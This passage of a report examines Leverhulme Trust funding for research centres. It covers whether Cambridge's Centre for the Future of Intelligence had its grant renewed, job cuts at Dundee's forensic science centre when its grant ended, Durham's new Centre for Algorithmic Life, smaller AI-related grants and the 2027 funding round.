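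The first argument works well for audits and testing but less well for some other research. A study of whether smartphones extend the human mind may be excellent philosophy, but it's hard to see how it would help anyone control an advanced AI system.

The case against breadth is that the Trust's money would have made more difference if CFI had kept it for work that few others would support. Sandberg, writing about FHI rather than criticising CFI, argues that many worthy topics are best left to others and that a group should work where its extra effort does the most good. In 2015 very few funders would pay for ten years of work on the dangers of advanced AI, while Templeton, Mercator and others later proved willing to fund research on culture and ethics.

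This is a good argument, but it assumes that CFI could have won the grant with a narrower plan. Given the Trust's criteria, a bid only about controlling superintelligence might well have lost, and the field would have got nothing. The argument is stronger as a criticism of what CFI did after 2020, when it already had the money and could have spent more of it on long-term safety.

The animal tests are harder to classify. CFI expected its research on kinds of intelligence to improve predictions of human-level AI and assessments of its risks, and a regulator would want to know what a system can do before its release. But Beyret and colleagues also hoped that their tests would lead to "many innovations in reinforcement learning", and Voudouris and colleagues wanted to help people build better AI. Matthew Crosby, who led the 2019 contest, later joined DeepMind. A test that reveals a weakness shows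 developers what to fix, so the same research can both make AI easier to assess and speed up its progress.

FHI was more focused, and its fate shows that focus also has risks. At its peak it had about 40 staff and a generous funder who shared its aims. Yet Sandberg reports that much of the 2018 grant went unspent because the faculty limited hiring. He blames the institute's decline on university bureaucracy, not its choice of subject, so the decline doesn't prove that a broad centre is safer. But it does mean that a Cambridge centre devoted to catastrophic risk would have needed more than the Trust's money to last ten years.

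## Was the Cambridge grant renewed, and what else has the Trust funded on AI and long-term risk?

By early December 2026, neither the Trust nor Cambridge seemed to have announced a renewal, extension or refusal of CFI's grant, or published an end date for it.

The Cambridge grant was probably due to run out between the summer of 2026 and the spring of 2027. Price described CFI's core funding as a ten-year grant and said the centre launched in October 2016, which would put the end in October 2026. But the ten years may have started earlier or later than the launch. Dundee, which won funding for its forensic science centre in the same round, dates its project from July 2016, and CFI didn't expect most of its researchers until April 2017.

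The Leverhulme Trust records the whole of a centre's grant in its accounts for the year of the award. It recorded no grants for research centres in 2023 or 2024, and the three winners in 2025 were new centres at other universities, so a second full-sized grant to CFI would almost certainly date from 2026. The trustees approved their 2024 accounts at the end of July 2025, so a 2026 award might not appear in the accounts until the summer of 2027. If the Trust only gave Cambridge more time to spend the original £10 million, the accounts might not show it.

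It's also unclear whether an existing centre can compete for another ten years. By April 2025 the Trust had spent £100 million on setting up ten centres. That averages £10 million each, the maximum grant, so it's unlikely that any centre had received a second one. The rule against duplicating an existing centre seems to be aimed at rivals, not at a centre that wants to continue. The University of Glasgow said in its briefing that the Trust had yet to publish guidance for the 2027 round.

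Even if CFI can bid, it would first have to win Cambridge's only place in the competition. The last round took about thirteen months from the call to the awards, and at that pace the next winners would hear in about March 2028. CFI would need other funding until then.

### CFI in 2026

CFI is still open. According to the *About* page of the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH), CFI has been part of ITH since November 2023, and ITH houses it with CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI to encourage them to collaborate. CFI and CSER still have separate leaders, with ITH's *People* page listing Rachel Adams as CFI's executive director and Sonja Amadae as director of CSER. In July 2026, ITH reported on CFI members at an EU scientific panel.

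The centre was also hiring in 2026. The University of Cambridge's *Postdoctoral Research Associate In Digital Minds (Fixed Term)* (2026) advertised a two-year post, starting in May, in a project led by Lucius Caviola. The researcher would study how people make moral judgements about AI systems, including what leads them to think that a system is conscious. The post should last until 2028 and the project has its own budget for travel and workshops, so the salary probably comes from another funder, though the advert doesn't name one.

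In July the University of Cambridge's *Administrative Assistant and Personal Assistant [Maternity Cover]* (2026) advertised a job at CFI for up to twelve months from September. Cambridge evidently expected the centre to be operating in 2027, whether or not the Trust was still funding it.

CFI's current budget isn't public. The University of Cambridge asks philanthropists and companies to support the centre, and the assistant's duties include fundraising. The executive director's do too, according to the university's *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity*, which offered that job for 2026 at three days a week. CFI had planned from the start to look for other money, so none of this means that it is in trouble.

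CFI also has a growing set of postgraduate courses. Student fees could give it an income that doesn't depend on any one funder, although its researchers would have to spend more time teaching.

### The end of a grant at Dundee

The University of Dundee's Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science was put at risk because its funding from the Trust was coming to an end. In early 2025 the university told about 24 staff at the centre that they might lose their jobs, according to The Courier, a local newspaper. The university was looking to close the centre within 16 months.

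The university said that the ten-year grant ran until July 2026 and that it was normal to consult staff as a large external project neared its end. But it also had a £30 million budget shortfall. Michael Marra, a Labour member of the Scottish Parliament and former deputy director of the centre, pointed out that the university paid some of the staff from its own funds. The end of the grant had therefore endangered jobs that it didn't fund.

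Marra later argued in The Courier that universities usually sustain research with income from teaching, and that cuts to Scottish student funding had made this harder. The centre's work had also attracted £15 million from a regional investment deal, but this was capital for commercialising the research and did little to cover salaries.

The threat to jobs at the forensic centre lasted for months. Scottish Legal News' *Dark clouds remain over Dundee University forensic science institute* reported that a new recovery plan more than halved the job cuts across the university, but the consultation at the centre continued. Staff went on strike for five days from 26 May 2025, partly over compulsory redundancies at the centre, according to *News and Events* from Dundee UCU, the local branch of the university staff union. That summer the university withdrew its general redundancy notice, but Dundee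 UCU said the interim principal was still reviewing the forensic jobs.

The centre survived. In October 2025 the Scottish Government chose it to host a national drug-testing laboratory, according to the University of Dundee's *Dundee to host National Testing and Research Laboratory to reduce drug deaths* (2025). In October 2026, three months after the grant was supposed to end, Scottish Legal News' *Dundee-led project unveils new tools to aid justice across Europe* listed it among the groups behind AI software that finds unclear or biased language in digital forensic reports. The university doesn't seem to have published how many of the 24 staff kept their jobs. Wider cuts continued, and the union counted 815 job losses across the university after November 2024.

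The University of Dundee research portal gives the centre's end date as 30 June 2029, almost three years after the July 2026 date in the university's statement. July 2026 is the better date for the original grant, since the university gave it publicly to explain why jobs were at risk. The later date may reflect an extension or a plan to continue the centre with other money. It isn't good evidence of a second grant, which the university would have had good reason to announce during a dispute over jobs.

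Cambridge isn't in a crisis like Dundee's, so CFI is probably in less danger. But each university has to decide what happens to its centre when the Trust's funding ends, and it may have other priorities by then.

### The Durham centre

The Trust made its second large AI award before CFI's ten years ended. Louise Amoore, a professor of political geography at Durham, won up to £10 million over ten years for the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life (LCAL). The Trust announced the result on 9 April 2025, according to Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Nehal Bhuta to lead research cluster in £10 million Leverhulme Centre* (2025). The round favoured the arts, humanities and social sciences, which suited Amoore. She had already written *Cloud Ethics*, a book on the ethics and politics of machine learning, and held a large European grant on a similar subject.

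The Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life opened in October 2025. Its main question is "how do we wish to live with and alongside algorithmic technologies?" Its researchers also ask how ideas of what it means to be human change as people work with algorithms. The centre gives decisions about welfare, immigration and healthcare as examples of where these questions matter. A welfare office may use patterns in old data to decide whom to investigate, and the official who signs the letter to that person may not know why the system picked them.

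LCAL has partners at York, Edinburgh, Amsterdam and Duke University in North Carolina. Each institution leads one of the main themes, and a fellowship programme lets researchers move between them. Nehal Bhuta, an international lawyer, runs Edinburgh's group on "decisions", which will study how people and algorithms together make high-stakes choices such as whom to target in war. He plans to recruit several postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students over the life of the centre. Other teams will study questions such as how AI is changing images and language. Durham University planned the first recruitment call for October 2025, so it's too early to judge the centre by its research.

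LCAL resembles CFI in its size, duration and network of partners, but the two centres were founded on different concerns. When Cambridge announced CFI in 2015, the release that the Future of Life Institute republished discussed human-level AI arriving this century and machines that might become much more intelligent than people. Durham's descriptions of LCAL concern systems that people already use, and don't mention superintelligence or extinction. AI researchers led two of CFI's three original spokes, while LCAL's best-known leaders are a geographer and a lawyer, although its team also includes computer scientists and mathematicians.

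The two centres differ partly because of timing. In 2015 a centre on the future of AI had to study many things that didn't exist yet, but by 2025 Amoore could point to ChatGPT. CFI has also moved towards present-day questions, so the two centres now overlap on subjects such as automated warfare and fairness. The trustees presumably thought LCAL was different enough not to duplicate CFI, and there's no sign that they meant it as a replacement.

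### Smaller AI grants

Most of the Trust's money goes to much smaller awards, and some of them support work on AI. How much is hard to tell, because the Trust's summary of its grants sorts them by scheme, not by subject. AI researchers can apply to several of these schemes:

| Scheme | Size of award | Total in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Research Project Grants | Up to £500,000 over five years | £49.6 million |
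| Early Career Fellowships | Half of a three-year salary, plus some research costs | £14.1 million |
| Research Fellowships | Up to £60,000 | £6.6 million |
| Philip Leverhulme Prizes | £100,000 | £3.0 million |

*Figures from the Leverhulme Trust's 2024 accounts.*

These schemes could easily matter more for AI than the centres do. If, hypothetically, just 5% of the money for Research Project Grants went to AI, that would be about £2.5 million a year, compared with at most about £2 million a year for CFI and LCAL together.

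A grant with "AI" in its title may not fund research on the future of AI. In 2025 Francesca Di Lodovico of King's College London won a fellowship for a project on neutrinos and AI, according to the Royal Society, which runs the scheme with the Trust's money. The fellowship frees a scientist from teaching and administration for up to a year. A similar Leverhulme-funded fellowship from the British Academy, on a topic unrelated to AI, was worth £75,644. Di Lodovico's project appears to use AI as a tool for physics, so it may produce good science but add little to what is known about the future of AI.

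The Trust also helps fund the British Academy's small grants, which provide up to £10,000 over two years for research expenses. A grant might cover a modest survey of public opinion on AI, but not a researcher's salary.

The Trust also makes larger awards for doctoral programmes. In 2023 it made eleven, each worth up to £2.2 million and covering fifteen students. A university could use one to train a group of AI researchers, but it would first have to choose AI over its other subjects, as in the centres competition.

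### Climate, space and war

The clearest example of the Trust funding work on another long-term risk is David Beerling's centre at Sheffield, which won up to £10 million in the same 2015 round as CFI. The centre studies climate change mitigation, including whether farmers can remove carbon dioxide from the air by spreading crushed rock on their fields. Its task is narrower than CFI's, and its success is easier to judge because researchers can measure how much carbon the rock takes up. Climate research had many more funders in 2015 than research on the risks of advanced AI, so the Trust's money probably made less difference to climate research as a whole.

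The Leverhulme Centre for Humanity and Space at Leicester, which won its funding in 2025, has a weaker connection to long-term risk. One of its four main questions is how to ensure peace, security and good governance in space, according to Space Park Leicester's *University of Leicester receives record £10m funding to establish Leverhulme Centre*. Nearly 10,000 satellites are in orbit, so a conflict there could do a lot of damage on Earth. But the centre will also study work in space, economic development and how to record human experience there, so only part of its £10 million should count as spending on risk. It expects to create 42 research positions.

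The third centre in that round, led by King's College London and Nottingham, aims to forecast and tackle slavery in war, which is a terrible harm but not a threat to humanity's survival.

The Trust does not fund medical research, which probably limits its support for work on pandemics, another subject CSER studies. It would not fund a team developing a vaccine, for example, though it might fund a historian of quarantine.

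### The centenary money and the 2027 round

In July 2025 the Trust marked its centenary by promising an extra £100 million for research. Times Higher Education's *£100 million investment ‘shows confidence’ in blue-sky research* (2025) gives the split:

- £50 million for five new research centres, each with up to £10 million
- £20 million for doctoral training, for at least 200 students
- £20 million for research leaders, who can each receive up to £1 million
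- £10 million for partnerships that support researchers from underrepresented groups

None of this is specifically for AI. The doctoral money may be the easiest part for AI researchers to use, because the Trust has made the awards bigger. The University of Oxford's *Leverhulme Doctoral Scholarships 2026* describes ten awards, each for up to 30 students, twice as many per award as in 2023. Imperial College London's *Leverhulme Centenary Doctoral Scholarships* puts the maximum at £5 million.

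The Trust is also cutting the share of Early Career Fellowship costs that universities must pay, which should help young researchers in poorer departments. It is closing two less popular schemes, for fellowships and study abroad, partly to fund this change.

The five new centres matter more to anyone hoping to win funding for an AI centre, as Cambridge did in 2015. Vignoles told Times Higher Education that experts should decide what is interesting and then "fight it out in the competition". The Trust plans no disciplinary restrictions, so a computer scientist could lead a bid on AI without having to satisfy the 2024 call's preference for the humanities and social sciences. The bid would still have to interest people outside computer science and avoid duplicating CFI or LCAL.

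The call opens in February 2027, and outline proposals are due in June. Each university can lead only one bid, so researchers face earlier internal deadlines, which at Glasgow and Bath fall before the call opens. The University of Glasgow set a deadline of 3 December 2026 for internal applications and will tell applicants its choice by 5 February. The University of Bath planned to pick its team from three finalists by the end of December.
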